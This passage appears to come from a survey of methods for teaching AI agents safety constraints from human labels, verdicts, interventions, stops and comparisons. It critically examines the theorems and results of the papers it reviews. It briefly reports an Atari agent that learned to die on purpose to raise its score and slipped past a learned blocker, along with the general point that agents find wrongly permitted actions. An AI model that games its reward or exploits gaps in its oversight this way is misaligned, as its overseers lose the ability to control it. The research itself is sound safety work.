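The designer sets σ between 0 and 1. At σ = 0 the agent considers only permission, and at σ = 1 only reward.

Suppose action A has a reward score of 0.9 and a permission score of 0.2, while action B has 0.5 and 0.9. A's total is 0.2 + 0.7σ and B's is 0.9 − 0.4σ. The totals are equal at σ = 7/11, or about 0.64. The agent picks B below that value and A above it, although the teacher's standard is the same in both cases.

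The learned boundary therefore acts as a penalty, and dividing the total by σ shows that its size is (1 − σ)/σ for each unit of missing permission. The penalty is 3 when σ is 0.25, 1 when σ is 0.5, and one third when σ is 0.75. Any σ below 0.5 gives a penalty above 1, which would prevent every violation if both scores were exact and some action was always permitted. Learned scores separate permitted from forbidden actions less sharply, and a smaller gap in permission reduces the penalty for a violation.

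The agent also gives up reward when it chooses between two permitted actions. At σ = 0.25, it picks a film with a permission score of 1.00 over one with 0.95 unless the second film's reward score is at least 0.15 higher. The child then gets a less enjoyable film, with no benefit to a parent who would allow both.

The random draws also cause a problem in the recommendation phase. The agent still draws a new permission score for every action in every round, although it has nothing to gain from trying actions that may be forbidden. Suppose σ = 0, and the draws for a permitted film have a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while those for a forbidden film have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The forbidden film gets the higher score in about 2.9% of rounds, or about 1,400 times in 50,000. If more labels had reduced its standard deviation to 0.1, this would happen about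 once in 90,000 rounds.

At σ = 0, the agent's chance of a violation in a given context never changes, so expected violations grow in proportion to T if the contexts keep coming from the same distribution. Balakrishnan and colleagues say violations grow more slowly than that at every σ below 1 in their film test. At σ = 0, this can't be true in expectation unless the agent commits no violations.

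### Two regret theorems

Balakrishnan and colleagues prove two upper bounds on regret. Both use a bound for ordinary Thompson sampling, which they print as

C(T) = (dγ/z) · √(T^(z+1)) · (ln(T) d) · ln(1/γ),

where the bound holds with probability 1 − γ and z is a constant between 0 and 1. Because the power of T is below 1, C(T) grows more slowly than T. The leading γ looks like a misprint. It would make the bound about 22 times smaller when γ falls from 0.05 to 0.001, although greater certainty should require a looser bound. Agrawal and Goyal's own theorem, which is proportional to d^(3/2)√T apart from logarithms, has no such factor.

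Theorem 1 measures regret against the policy that earns the most reward and ignores the teacher:

R(T) ≤ σ C(T) + (1 − σ) c T D.

Here c is the length of the longest context vector, and D measures how far the learned permission weights are from the best reward weights. The printed theorem uses the sum of the two sets of weights, but the proof starts from their difference. Balakrishnan and colleagues conclude that the regret bound reduces to the ordinary one when the two policies are close, which follows only from the difference.

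The second term grows in proportion to T whenever reward and permission disagree. With σ = 0.25, c = 1 and D = 0.5, it allows a loss of 0.375 per round, or 18,750 over 50,000 rounds. Any agent that obeys the teacher's labels must lose some reward this way.

Theorem 2 avoids the term by changing the comparison policy. The new policy knows the true weights for reward and permission and blends them with an ideal weight σ*. The bound is

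R(T) ≤ max(σ*, σ) C(T) + max(1 − σ*, 1 − σ) C(N).

This can't hold in general when σ differs from σ*. In the earlier example, if σ* = 0.5 and σ = 0.75, action A is worth 0.55 under σ* and action B is worth 0.70, so the ideal policy picks B. The agent's totals, which use σ, are 0.725 for A and 0.60 for B, so it picks A and loses 0.15 in every round, even if its estimates of all four scores are exact. The total loss grows in proportion to T.

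The proof has another gap even when σ equals σ*. The term C(N) sums errors over the N teaching rounds, but errors in the learned permission weights affect all T recommendation rounds. If the agent still misjudges a film after the teacher's last label, it can repeat that mistake for as long as it runs.

Neither theorem limits the number of violations. Theorem 1 compares the agent with a policy that may commit them freely, and Theorem 2 with one that commits them whenever σ* makes them worthwhile, as with action A at σ* = 0.75. The evidence that BCTS follows a teacher's standard therefore comes from its experiments.

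### The film experiment

Balakrishnan and colleagues used MovieLens, a public collection of 20 million film ratings. They kept the 100 users who had rated the most films and the 1,000 films with the most ratings, and predicted the missing ratings from other users' ratings. MovieLens contains no parental rules, so they constructed some. They assigned each user an age band at random, following US census proportions, and made a table that marked each of ten genre features as allowed or forbidden for each of seven age bands. A film was forbidden for a user if any of its genres was forbidden at that user's age.

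The context is a film, and the action is choosing which of the 100 users to recommend it to, the reverse of the family account. This makes obedience easier, because the agent needs only one suitable user for each film, whereas a family recommender has to find suitable films for one particular child.

For each run, Balakrishnan and colleagues used 200 films for teaching and different films for the 50,000 recommendations. They averaged the results over five choices of teaching films. The table shows the results after 50,000 labels, with regret averaged per recommendation. The last row shows a baseline agent that knew the constraint and removed forbidden actions before choosing.

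| Setting | Regret, random teaching | Violations, random teaching | Regret, Thompson teaching | Violations, Thompson teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 | 0.289 | 1.0 | 0.288 | 322.2 |
| σ = 0.25 | 0.245 | 6.6 | 0.242 | 348.6 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.205 | 200.2 | 0.224 | 525.0 |
| σ = 0.75 | 0.183 | 2,582.4 | 0.212 | 2,198.4 |
| σ = 1 | 0.182 | 27,541.0 | 0.182 | 23,390.4 |
| Constraint known | 0.222 | 0 | 0.220 | 0 |

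At σ = 1 the agent ignored the labels, and about half of its recommendations violated the constraint. At σ = 0.25 with random teaching, about one in 7,600 did. Regret rose from 0.182 to 0.245, but the agent that knew the constraint had a regret of 0.222, so most of the increase came from obeying the constraint itself.

The results with random teaching fit the idea that σ sets a penalty for each violation. Raising σ from 0.5 to 0.75 added 2,382 violations and reduced total regret by about 1,100, or 0.46 per extra violation. That is between the penalties of 1 and one third that these settings imply. Raising σ from 0.75 to 1 added almost 25,000 violations but reduced total regret by only about 50. In nearly all of those violations, the agent could have earned almost as much reward by choosing a permitted user.

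Some differences in the table can't be due to teaching. The agent at σ = 1 doesn't use its labels, yet it committed 23,390 violations in one set of runs and 27,541 in the other, about 18% more. Variation of that proportion is far too small to explain the gap between 348.6 and 6.6. Random teaching also led to fewer violations at all five label counts tested, from 5,000 to 100,000, whenever σ was 0.5 or less. At σ = 0.75, neither method was consistently better.

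Balakrishnan and colleagues single out σ = 0.25 with 100,000 random labels, reporting that the agent made no violations and earned more than a baseline agent that knew the constraint. Their results table gives 4.6 violations for this setting, and zero only at σ = 0. The agent's regret of 0.222 is lower than the baseline's 0.229, but the baseline's regret varied from 0.207 to 0.229 across runs where the labels couldn't affect it. The agent's advantage amounts to about 350 units of reward over 50,000 rounds, which is too large for 4.6 violations to explain. It must come from chance or from how the two agents explored, since the baseline still had to learn which users liked which films.

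### The Warfarin experiment

The medical test used patient data on Warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies between patients. The context had 39 features, including age, sex and other drugs taken. The agent could prescribe a low, medium or high dose, or none, and earned a reward for the correct dose. Balakrishnan and colleagues supposed that two extra features were randomly distributed among the patients and that Warfarin would greatly reduce the quality of life of anyone who had both. The constraint required the agent to give these patients no dose.

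Reward and permission conflict more sharply here than in the film test, because the only permitted treatment for a patient with both features earns no reward. At σ = 1, the agent committed about 5,100 violations in 20,000 choices, or roughly one for every four patients. If each feature affects half of the patients, a quarter have both, so this agent was giving the drug to nearly everyone who shouldn't have it. The regret figures are consistent with this. An agent that loses an average of 0.37 through dosing errors on each patient who may have the drug, and 1 on each of the quarter who may not, should have a regret of about 0.53 per patient, and the agent that knew the constraint had 0.527.

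Balakrishnan and colleagues report in their text that, after 50,000 labels, BCTS at σ = 0.25 matched this baseline with about 75 violations per 1,000 choices, compared with "nearly 20,000" in total for the other agents. Their tables don't support either figure. A rate of 75 per 1,000 fits the run with 5,000 labels and Thompson teaching, and no agent exceeded about 5,150 violations. These are the results at σ = 0.25.

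| Labels | Violations, Thompson teaching | Regret, Thompson teaching | Violations, random teaching | Regret, random teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1,488.0 | 0.558 | 210.8 | 0.553 |
| 10,000 | 765.4 | 0.594 | 180.0 | 0.541 |
| 50,000 | 2,704.8 | 0.522 | 182.8 | 0.523 |
| 75,000 | 4,752.2 | 0.390 | 164.0 | 0.532 |
| 100,000 | 4,713.6 | 0.383 | 169.8 | 0.525 |

With 50,000 labels, the violation rate was 135 per 1,000 after Thompson teaching and 9 per 1,000 after random teaching. With 75,000 or more, the agent taught by Thompson sampling broke the rule almost as often as one that had never been taught. But at σ = 0, where reward had no influence, Thompson teaching was slightly better than random teaching for every label count except 5,000. With 50,000 labels, there were 92.8 violations after Thompson teaching and 135.8 after random teaching.

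At σ = 0.5 both kinds of teaching failed and produced more than 3,800 violations at every label count. With exact scores, σ = 0.5 would have prevented these violations, because a forbidden dose could at best have tied with giving no dose. The violations must therefore have come from errors in the learned scores and from the random draws.

### Why random choices taught better

A small calculation shows how Thompson teaching can work at σ = 0 and fail at σ = 0.25. Suppose the agent fits a straight line relating the permission for a dose to how many of the two extra features a patient has. Random teaching covers patients with none, one and both in the proportions 1 : 2 : 1. For patients with both, the best-fitting line then gives a dose a permission score of 0.25, compared with 1 for no dose. At σ = 0.25, a forbidden dose would need a reward score of at least 2.25 for the agent to choose it.

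Thompson sampling soon learns to avoid giving doses to patients with both features, so it collects few labels for doses given to them. Suppose its labels for a dose come from 1,000 patients with no extra features, 2,000 with one and only 50 with both. Nearly all the labels are approvals, so the line stays high and gives the dose a score of 0.87 for patients with both features. This is below 1, so giving no dose still wins at σ = 0. But at σ = 0.25, a reward score of 0.39 is enough for the forbidden dose to win. Thompson sampling only has to rank the best action first, whereas a blend with reward also depends on how far apart the scores are. Balakrishnan and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the pattern in their results.

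*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) studies the general problem and compares two uses of a trial. Doctors testing treatments for a severe disease want to lose as little as possible during the trial, because each wrong choice harms a patient. A company testing face creams cares mainly about the quality of the cream it eventually sells. Bubeck and colleagues use the term "simple regret" for how far the final choice falls short of the best option.

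They prove that low regret during a trial limits how good the final choice can be. An algorithm that keeps its total regret as low as possible tries each inferior action only about ln n times in n rounds, so its simple regret can fall no faster than some power of 1/n. The simple regret of an algorithm that tries all actions equally often falls exponentially. However, they find that a regret-minimising algorithm can still do better when n is small or moderate.

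The teaching phase resembles the cream test if the agent only asks about films without showing them. Asking about a forbidden film then does no more harm than asking about a permitted one, so the agent has no reason to avoid it. The theorem doesn't apply directly, though, because it assumes that the actions have different success rates, all below 100%, and every permitted action in these experiments always received approval.

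*The Fallacy of Minimizing Cumulative Regret in the Sequential Task Setting* (2024) comes closer to the two phases of BCTS. It reports simulations in which an agent learns on one task and then has to choose a policy for another. In one simulation, the two tasks reward different things. The agent used UCB, an algorithm that picks the action with the highest plausible reward. Its average regret on the first task shrank, but its policy for the second never improved. When the agent chose at random in 10% of rounds, its error on the second task fell to zero, but its average regret on the first stopped shrinking. *Contextual Bandits in a Survey Experiment on Charitable Giving* (2022) similarly hypothesizes that standard bandit algorithms drop actions too quickly to provide good data for learning a policy afterwards.

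Random teaching is suitable only when the actions are hypothetical. In the film test, roughly half of the recommendations made without regard to the constraint were forbidden. If a recommender had to show each film to get a label, collecting 50,000 random labels could mean showing forbidden films tens of thousands of times.

### Fifty thousand labels for a table of seventy entries

The 200 teaching films and 100 users make 20,000 pairs, so 50,000 labels average 2.5 per pair. If the pairs are chosen at random, the teacher labels about 92% of them at least once, which is more work than any parent would do. With 5,000 random labels, which is still a lot of work, the agent at σ = 0.25 committed 258 violations, compared with 6.6 for 50,000 labels.

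Yet the hidden standard was a table of only 70 entries, which a parent could fill in within minutes. The agent needed so many labels partly because it had to learn ten permission weights separately for each of 100 users. It wasn't given their ages, so it couldn't use a label for one 14-year-old to learn about another. A model that used age as a feature could share labels between users and would probably need far fewer.

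The constructed rules were also unusually easy to learn, because they depended only on age and genre and the simulated teacher never made a mistake. A real parent might object to one cruel scene in a film that the catalogue lists as a family comedy. If the agent recommended such a film, the parent could lower σ, but that would only make the agent follow the same mistaken boundary more closely.

The slider has a separate problem when the user also sets the standard. Nicholas Mattei, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that people who can express a limit on their own viewing can also override it. BCTS therefore fits a parent and child, or a doctor and patient, better than it fits one adult trying to watch less television.

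### What later work changed

Francesca Rossi, who led the research, told VentureBeat in 2018 that the team had also experimented with examples that expressed priorities instead of a yes or no, and that it planned to put constraints on sequences of actions. *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* addresses sequences. Its agent learns constraints from demonstrations, and a contextual bandit switches between a policy that follows the constraints and one that pursues reward.

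*Leveraging User-Triggered Supervision in Contextual Bandits* (Agarwal, Gentile and Marinov, 2023) studies a related problem in which some teaching continues during use. The main example is a program that suggests the next word as someone types. If the user rejects a suggestion, they type the word they wanted, which shows the program what the best action would have been. The program receives these corrections only in some rounds, and its suggestions affect which ones.

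They replace the fixed penalty with a limit. The agent maximises expected reward among policies whose average departure from the users' preferred actions is within ε of the smallest achievable. The designer chooses ε, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty to enforce the limit. The limit still applies to an average, so it allows individual departures.

Their algorithm, Explore First, Blend Optimally, spends half of its early rounds picking actions at random and recording the rewards. It spends the other half taking an action that always reveals the user's preference, such as offering no suggestion. It then mixes the two kinds of data to estimate reward, and chooses the mixing weight by testing several candidates on held-out rewards. Unlike the designer's σ in BCTS, which determines how much reward can excuse a violation, this weight affects only the reward estimate, because a separate constraint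 limits departures from the user's preferences.

Agarwal and colleagues also measure regret separately for reward and for the constraint, and prove that for any algorithm, at least one of the two grows in proportion to T^(2/3) in the worst case. Their algorithm matches this rate. For T = 50,000, that is about 1,360 before constant factors, compared with 224 for the √T rate common in ordinary bandits. They obtain √T for both under favourable conditions, such as when users stay silent only if the suggestion was close to what they wanted. These guarantees need feedback from the user, because the constraint regret can grow in proportion to T if the user never reveals a preferred action, even after very poor suggestions.

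## Learning from verdicts on whole courses of action

No parent would label fifty thousand single recommendations. Judging a whole week of viewing at once takes far less work, but the agent then has to work out which films led to the verdict. Machine learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. It gets harder as the sequence of states and actions, called a trajectory, gets longer, for example when a robot takes hundreds of small steps to cross a room.

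### What one verdict says about each step

If the teacher calls a trajectory unsafe whenever any step in it is forbidden, a "safe" verdict clears every step, but an "unsafe" one doesn't show which step was to blame. Let pₜ be the agent's probability that step t is permitted. If the agent treats the steps as independent, the probabilities of the two verdicts on a trajectory of T steps are

P(safe) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

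P(unsafe) = 1 − p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T.

If the agent thinks three films are permitted with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, a safe verdict has probability 0.405 and an unsafe one 0.595. If the parent says "unsafe", Bayes' rule divides each film's probability of being forbidden by 0.595, which raises it from 0.5 to 0.84 for the third film and from 0.1 to 0.17 for the other two. If the parent later approves a week containing the first two films and a documentary, those two films are permitted, so the third must have been the forbidden one.

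An unsafe verdict on a long trajectory gives the agent little information about which steps are forbidden. If each of 50 steps starts with a 2% chance of being forbidden, the verdict raises that chance to only 3.1%. The agent therefore needs many verdicts on overlapping trajectories.

### Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) presents an algorithm for this problem called Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF). The agent learns a task by trial and error. Each state-action pair has a hidden cost of 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The designer sets a limit on the total cost but can't write down the cost function.

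The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy and records the trajectories.
2. An evaluator, either a person or a program, judges some of them.
3. The agent uses all the verdicts so far to estimate the cost of each step.
4. The agent updates its policy to earn more reward while keeping the estimated cost within the limit.

In the second step, the evaluator watches a whole trajectory and then judges it in consecutive segments of k steps. A segment is unsafe if any step in it is unsafe. The evaluator gives one verdict if k is the length of the trajectory, and labels every step if k is 1.

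Chirra and colleagues found that the obvious way to estimate the costs, choosing the probabilities pₜ that make the observed verdicts most likely, fails on long segments because a product of hundreds of probabilities is close to zero. Even if every step has a 98% chance of being safe, the product over 1,000 steps is about two in a billion. The gradients, which determine how training adjusts the neural network, vanished or exploded.

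They therefore replace the probability of an unsafe verdict, 1 − p₁ × … × p_k, with (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − p_k). For the three films above, this changes 0.595 to 0.005. The new expression is the probability that every step is forbidden, so the algorithm treats "at least one was bad" as if it meant "all were bad". In practice, this means copying the verdict on a segment to each of its steps and training an ordinary classifier on the result. The best possible estimate for a step is then

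p = g / (g + b),

where g is how often the step occurs in safe segments and b is how often it occurs in unsafe ones. The agent treats the step as forbidden if p is below one half.

With this crude method, the agent always recognises a forbidden step if the verdicts are correct, because such a step never occurs in a safe segment and so its g is zero. The only errors are false prohibitions, which happen when a permitted step occurs mostly alongside forbidden ones. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy's estimated cost is never below its true cost, so if the estimated cost is within the limit, the true cost is too. The proof assumes correct verdicts, a perfectly fitted classifier and feedback on every state and action. A neural network trained on a sample of trajectories may not satisfy the last two assumptions.

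False prohibitions can be very common when the agent often misbehaves. Suppose a permitted film always appears in a week with four others, each of which has a chance q of being forbidden. Once q exceeds 16%, more than half of those weeks are unsafe, and the agent classes the permitted film as forbidden. With 50 steps per trajectory, this happens once q exceeds 1.4%. In an extreme case, Chirra and colleagues used a segment length of 1 in a driving simulator, where an untrained agent drove so badly that an evaluator would have marked every long segment unsafe.

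False prohibitions can also persist while the evaluator is still present, because the agent avoids the step and so gets no new feedback on it. A false permission is easier to correct, because the agent keeps taking the step and the evaluator keeps rejecting it. Chirra and colleagues suggest this is partly why agents that kept only recent feedback became too cautious.

### Choosing which trajectories to show

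An evaluator can't judge every trajectory, so RLSF shows the evaluator only those that contain at least a set number of new states. A state is new if it has not appeared in any trajectory the evaluator has judged. Two states of a simulated robot are almost never identical, so the algorithm groups similar states and checks whether a group is new. As the policy stabilizes, the agent meets fewer new states, and RLSF shows the evaluator fewer trajectories.

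Chirra and colleagues compared this novelty rule with random selection and with selecting the trajectories whose steps the classifier was least sure about. The novelty rule worked best, using about 1,950 trajectories against a budget of 2,000 for the other methods, though the researchers averaged only three runs of each method.

### Results with simulated verdicts

The experiments used simulated robots, and a program computed the verdicts from the true cost. In the Circle tasks, the robot earns reward for moving around a circle but must stay between two boundaries. HalfCheetah and Walker2d are running and walking robots with a speed limit. In the Goal and Push tasks, the robot must avoid obstacles. The table shows seven of the eleven benchmark tasks. The comparison agent had access to the true cost. Its figures are from its best run, while the RLSF figures are averages over six runs.

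| Task | Return, RLSF | Return, cost known | Violations, RLSF | Violations, cost known | Trajectories judged | Verdicts per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 36.4 | 45.3 | 1.9% of steps | 0.4% | 890 | 1 |
| Car Circle | 9.4 | 14.3 | 0.54% | 0.84% | 1,063 | 1 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,113 | 2,787 | 0.06% | 0.42% | 4,113 | 1 |
| Walker2d | 2,783 | 2,947 | 0.05% | 0.16% | 4,170 | 1 |
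| Point Goal | 24.7 | 26.2 | cost 35.1, limit 40 | 34.2 | 7,892 | 1,000 |
| Car Goal | 24.3 | 27.4 | cost 41.3, limit 40 | 41.7 | 3,867 | 1,000 |
| Point Push | 2.7 | 6.0 | cost 30.5, limit 35 | 26.1 | 6,409 | 1,000 |

The limit was zero in the first four tasks, and RLSF came close but did not meet it. In Point Circle, 1.9% is between nine and ten unsafe steps per 500-step run.

Two other methods imitated trajectories the evaluator marked as good and steered away from bad ones. They did much worse, even though they received a verdict on every trajectory. In HalfCheetah, one broke the speed limit in 59% of steps, and the other never broke it but earned a return of only 257.

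The last column of the table matters most for reducing the teacher's work. In the obstacle tasks, the robot touches an obstacle so briefly that a verdict on the whole trajectory reveals little about what made it unsafe, so Chirra and colleagues used a label for every step. Point Goal therefore took about 7.9 million labels, compared with 890 for Point Circle. The evidence that RLSF can learn from one verdict per trajectory comes from the tasks with a fixed boundary or a speed limit.

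Chirra and colleagues also used a learned cost to train a different robot on the same task without new verdicts. In the Circle task, the second robot violated the boundaries in 0.18% of steps, compared with 0.63% for one trained on the true cost, but its return was also lower (2.00 against 2.69). An overestimated cost would produce both differences.

### When the total matters more than any one step

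RLSF assumes that each step is safe or unsafe in itself, which doesn't fit a parent who objects only to several frightening films in a row. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) handles such cases by assuming that a trajectory becomes unacceptable once a running total passes a limit. The agent knows neither how much each step adds to the total nor what the limit is.

A neural network reads the trajectory step by step and keeps a running estimate of the probability that it is still acceptable. Suppose this estimate is 0.98 after the first film, then 0.95, 0.38 and 0.36. The factor by which each film lowers the estimate measures how much that film contributes to making the trajectory unacceptable. The third film multiplies the estimate by 0.4, and the others barely change it. Taking minus the logarithm of each factor gives penalties of 0.02, 0.03, 0.92 and 0.05, which the agent can add up like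 any other penalties. Because the network takes earlier films into account, the same frightening film can receive a small penalty on Monday and a large one on Friday.

The estimate can never rise again, so the method doesn't suit a parent who would forgive a frightening film if two gentle ones followed it.

The designer chooses what fraction of trajectories must be acceptable, and Low and colleagues use 90%. Their algorithm enforces this by limiting the expected total cost to −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, which is stricter than the 90% target. If the network gives bad trajectories a 1% chance of being acceptable and good ones 100%, each bad trajectory has a cost of 4.6, so only about 2.3% of all trajectories can be bad, rather than 10%.

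In eight simulated tasks with a true limit of 25, the new method's average cost stayed below the limit in every task. RLSF, which needs to know the limit, stayed below it in seven. In five of those, RLSF's cost was under 6, which is consistent with an algorithm that overestimates costs. The new method used between 2,749 and 5,830 labelled trajectories per task and RLSF used between 3,244 and 15,227, although RLSF needed fewer in both Point Circle tasks. Low and colleagues also ran a small test in which a person judged whether HalfCheetah fell over within 150 steps. With 100 labelled trajectories per run, their method produced acceptable trajectories more often than RLSF.

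### A person who blocks the action

A teacher who watches the agent can step in before a forbidden action takes effect. Each intervention labels one action in one state, so it is fairly clear what the teacher objected to. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this on Atari video games. Two of the researchers took turns as overseer, watching every frame for about four and a half hours while an agent learned to play. Whenever the agent was about to do something the researchers had defined as a catastrophe, the overseer replaced its action with a safe one and gave it a penalty.

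The software stored every action with a label showing whether the overseer had blocked it. A classifier called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over from the overseer for another 12 to 24 hours of play. Saunders and colleagues set its threshold low enough to catch every known catastrophe, so it also blocked some actions that should have been allowed.

In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was agents shooting their own defensive barriers. Agents with an overseer learned both games without a catastrophe, while agents without one had more than ten thousand in each. In Road Runner, the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, which can happen in many ways. The Blocker reduced the death rate from 50 to 1 per 10,000 frames.

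An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker had failed badly. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat the first level and score more points there than on the second. After 16 million frames, the agent started waiting in the top right corner of the screen until its pursuer killed it. The Blocker didn't stop this, presumably because that part of the screen looked different from its training examples. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. The case shows that a boundary can look accurate on held-out examples and still fail in use, because an agent that scores more by crossing the boundary will eventually find forbidden actions that it wrongly permits.

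Saunders and colleagues also tested a penalty without blocking. In Pong, the penalty was larger than the maximum reward for a whole game, yet the agent never stopped causing catastrophes. Once it had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it rarely received the penalty, and further training gradually made it forget what it had learned. Its probability of making the forbidden move varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The Blocker prevented this because it stayed in place after the agent had learned the game.

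The labour cost is the main obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

time per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training.

For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. The time was short because a new agent attempts catastrophes often. A trained agent attempts one only about every 100,000 frames, so collecting 120 examples from it would have taken 110 days. They estimate that the overseer would need at least a year for Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player can walk off ledges in many different rooms.

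Blocking also works only if the overseer can still prevent the harm at the last moment, and Saunders and colleagues chose their catastrophes with this in mind. A player who loses a point in Pong may have made the decisive mistake hundreds of frames earlier, so an overseer who blocked only the final move would be labelling the wrong action.

Later work on robots makes more use of each intervention. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes two examples. RLIF gives the agent a negative reward when a person steps in, so the person's own actions don't have to be good. HIL-SERL stores the person's corrections both as demonstrations and as ordinary experience. Both still need someone to watch the robot and decide when to step in. *UniIntervene++* passes these decisions to a separate agent that learns alongside the robot's policy, and keeps human takeover as a last resort.

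### A person who stops the run

A stop signal ends the run and sends the agent back to its starting point. It is easier to give than a correction but harder to interpret. People usually stop an agent when they expect trouble ahead, so the state in which the signal arrives may be harmless.

Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, model this with a formula for the probability that a teacher stops an agent that is in state s and follows policy π:

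P(stop) = 1 − exp( −α E( Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ) ).

Here c is the danger of each future step, t counts the steps from now, and α and γ describe how cautious the teacher is. Suppose the agent will certainly hit one obstacle in ten steps, with a danger of 1, and α is 1. A teacher with γ = 0.8 has a 10% chance of stopping it now, and one with γ = 0.97 has a 52% chance. If the agent doesn't know γ, it can't tell whether the teacher stopped it because of something close by or something far ahead. Loftin and colleagues' dog trainers posed a similar problem, because what their silence meant depended on their habits.

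The agent starts with a prior belief about which features of a state are dangerous and updates it after each run. Runs without a stop count as evidence of safety. Poletti and colleagues tested this method in a simulated space with one goal and five hazards, where a simulated teacher gave ten pieces of feedback in each of 100 interactions. The trained agent collected about five times as much reward as the best agent that ignored the hazards. This is surprising because avoiding hazards can't raise the highest reward available, so the other agents must have been far from the best policy. The simulated teacher also followed the formula that the agent assumed, and a real teacher might not.

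To test the formula, Poletti and colleagues showed 100 volunteers nine videos of an agent and asked whether and when they would stop it. They compared the answers with the formula's predictions for four of the videos, using several values of γ. In three of the four, the median stopping time was close to the prediction for at least one value of γ. This is weak support for the formula, since the researchers could pick the best-fitting γ after seeing the answers.

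Stops are less useful for learning what a person wants overall. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists them among the kinds of feedback that can't teach a reward function on their own. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives a reason. It treats a stop as a comparison between the shortened trajectory and the full one. A parent who switches a film off halfway would rather the child saw half of it than all of it, but the child can't learn from this how the film compares with any other. The paper proves that comparisons between different trajectories leave strictly less uncertainty about the reward than stops do.

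### Comparisons need a zero point

Under the usual model of comparisons, they cannot show whether a response is forbidden. This model, named after Bradley and Terry, gives each option a score and assumes that the probability of choosing one over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Suppose the scores measure harm, and a score above zero means forbidden. If two responses score 3 and 1, the model predicts that people will call the first more harmful 88% of the time. The same is true if they score −1 and −3. Both responses are forbidden in the first case and permitted in the second, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two cases.

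Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, fill the gap by collecting labels as well as comparisons. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's comparisons of its responses, often using a single scale for everything people like. In *Safe RLHF*, annotators first marked each response as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then compared two responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. When a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful, but a refusal is less harmful. An annotator with only one scale would have to decide how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness.

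The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model, and the harmlessness judgements train a cost model. For the cost model, Dai and colleagues imagine a response on the boundary between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. They fix this zero point by treating each label as a comparison with the imaginary response, where "unsafe" means more harmful and "safe" means less harmful. Each label still covers a whole response, so an "unsafe" label on a long answer doesn't show which sentence caused it.

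Training then maximises the reward subject to a limit on the cost. Dai and colleagues first state the limit as a cost of at most zero for every response, but this is hard to guarantee, so they limit the average cost instead. Nine very safe responses with a cost of −1 can therefore offset one harmful response with a cost of 8. The designer can tighten the limit by adding a margin, but this doesn't remove the problem. Human evaluators found that three rounds of training made the model Alpaca-7B both more helpful and less harmful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which builds on this method, points out that the method offers no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet its limit.

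### Comparisons that mix several aims

Many collections of comparisons don't separate safety from other aims. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, ask whether an agent can still find a safety standard in such comparisons if the people who made them wanted different things but shared limits. For example, families with different tastes in films may all refuse to show their children gore.

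Lin and Brown model each person's reward as a personal part plus a shared penalty K for every unsafe step. Suppose trajectories have 50 steps and the personal part is between −1 and 1 per step. The personal part can then favour an unsafe trajectory over a safe one by at most 100. If K is above 100, everyone prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one, and Lin and Brown prove that a single reward model trained on unlimited comparisons will also score every safe trajectory higher. The result assumes that nobody would trade safety for enjoyment, which is false if, for example, a parent would accept one gory scene in an excellent film.

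This learned reward also contains people's personal aims. If one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the learned reward ranks all trajectories exactly as that group does. With 100 trajectories, the share that guarantees this lies between 50% and 99%, depending on which trajectories people disagree about. Adding the learned reward to the reward for a new task would then pull the agent towards the majority's favourite behaviour as well as towards safety.

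Lin and Brown avoid adding rewards. Their method sorts the comparisons by the type of person who seems to have made them and trains a separate policy, or skill, for each type. For a new task, the agent can only choose which skill to use at each step. Every skill should respect the shared limits, so switching between skills should too. The agent can't use a permitted behaviour that none of the skills includes, so the method also produces false prohibitions.

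The table gives averages over six simulated robot environments. Task reward is 1 for an agent that knows the true safety penalty, and safety cost is 1 for an agent that ignores safety.

| Method | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores safety | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Knows the true safety penalty | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Learns from comparisons about safety alone | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Adds the learned reward to the task reward, with equal weights | 0.82 | 0.05 |
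| Switches between skills, trained through a learned reward | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Switches between skills, trained directly on comparisons | 0.92 | 0.02 |

Asking about safety separately gave the best results among the methods that had to learn the standard, so switching between skills is mainly useful when only mixed comparisons are available. Switching had a larger advantage over adding rewards when one group supplied ten times as many comparisons as the others. Its average scores then got worse by less than 0.02, compared with at least 0.1 for adding rewards.

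In a small test with language-style choices, switching between skills reduced the safety cost from 0.24 to zero but also lowered the task reward from 0.95 to 0.75. In the robot experiments, programs generated the comparisons. When Lin and Brown flipped some of the answers at random, the task reward hardly changed but the safety cost rose, so the task reward alone would not show the loss of safety.

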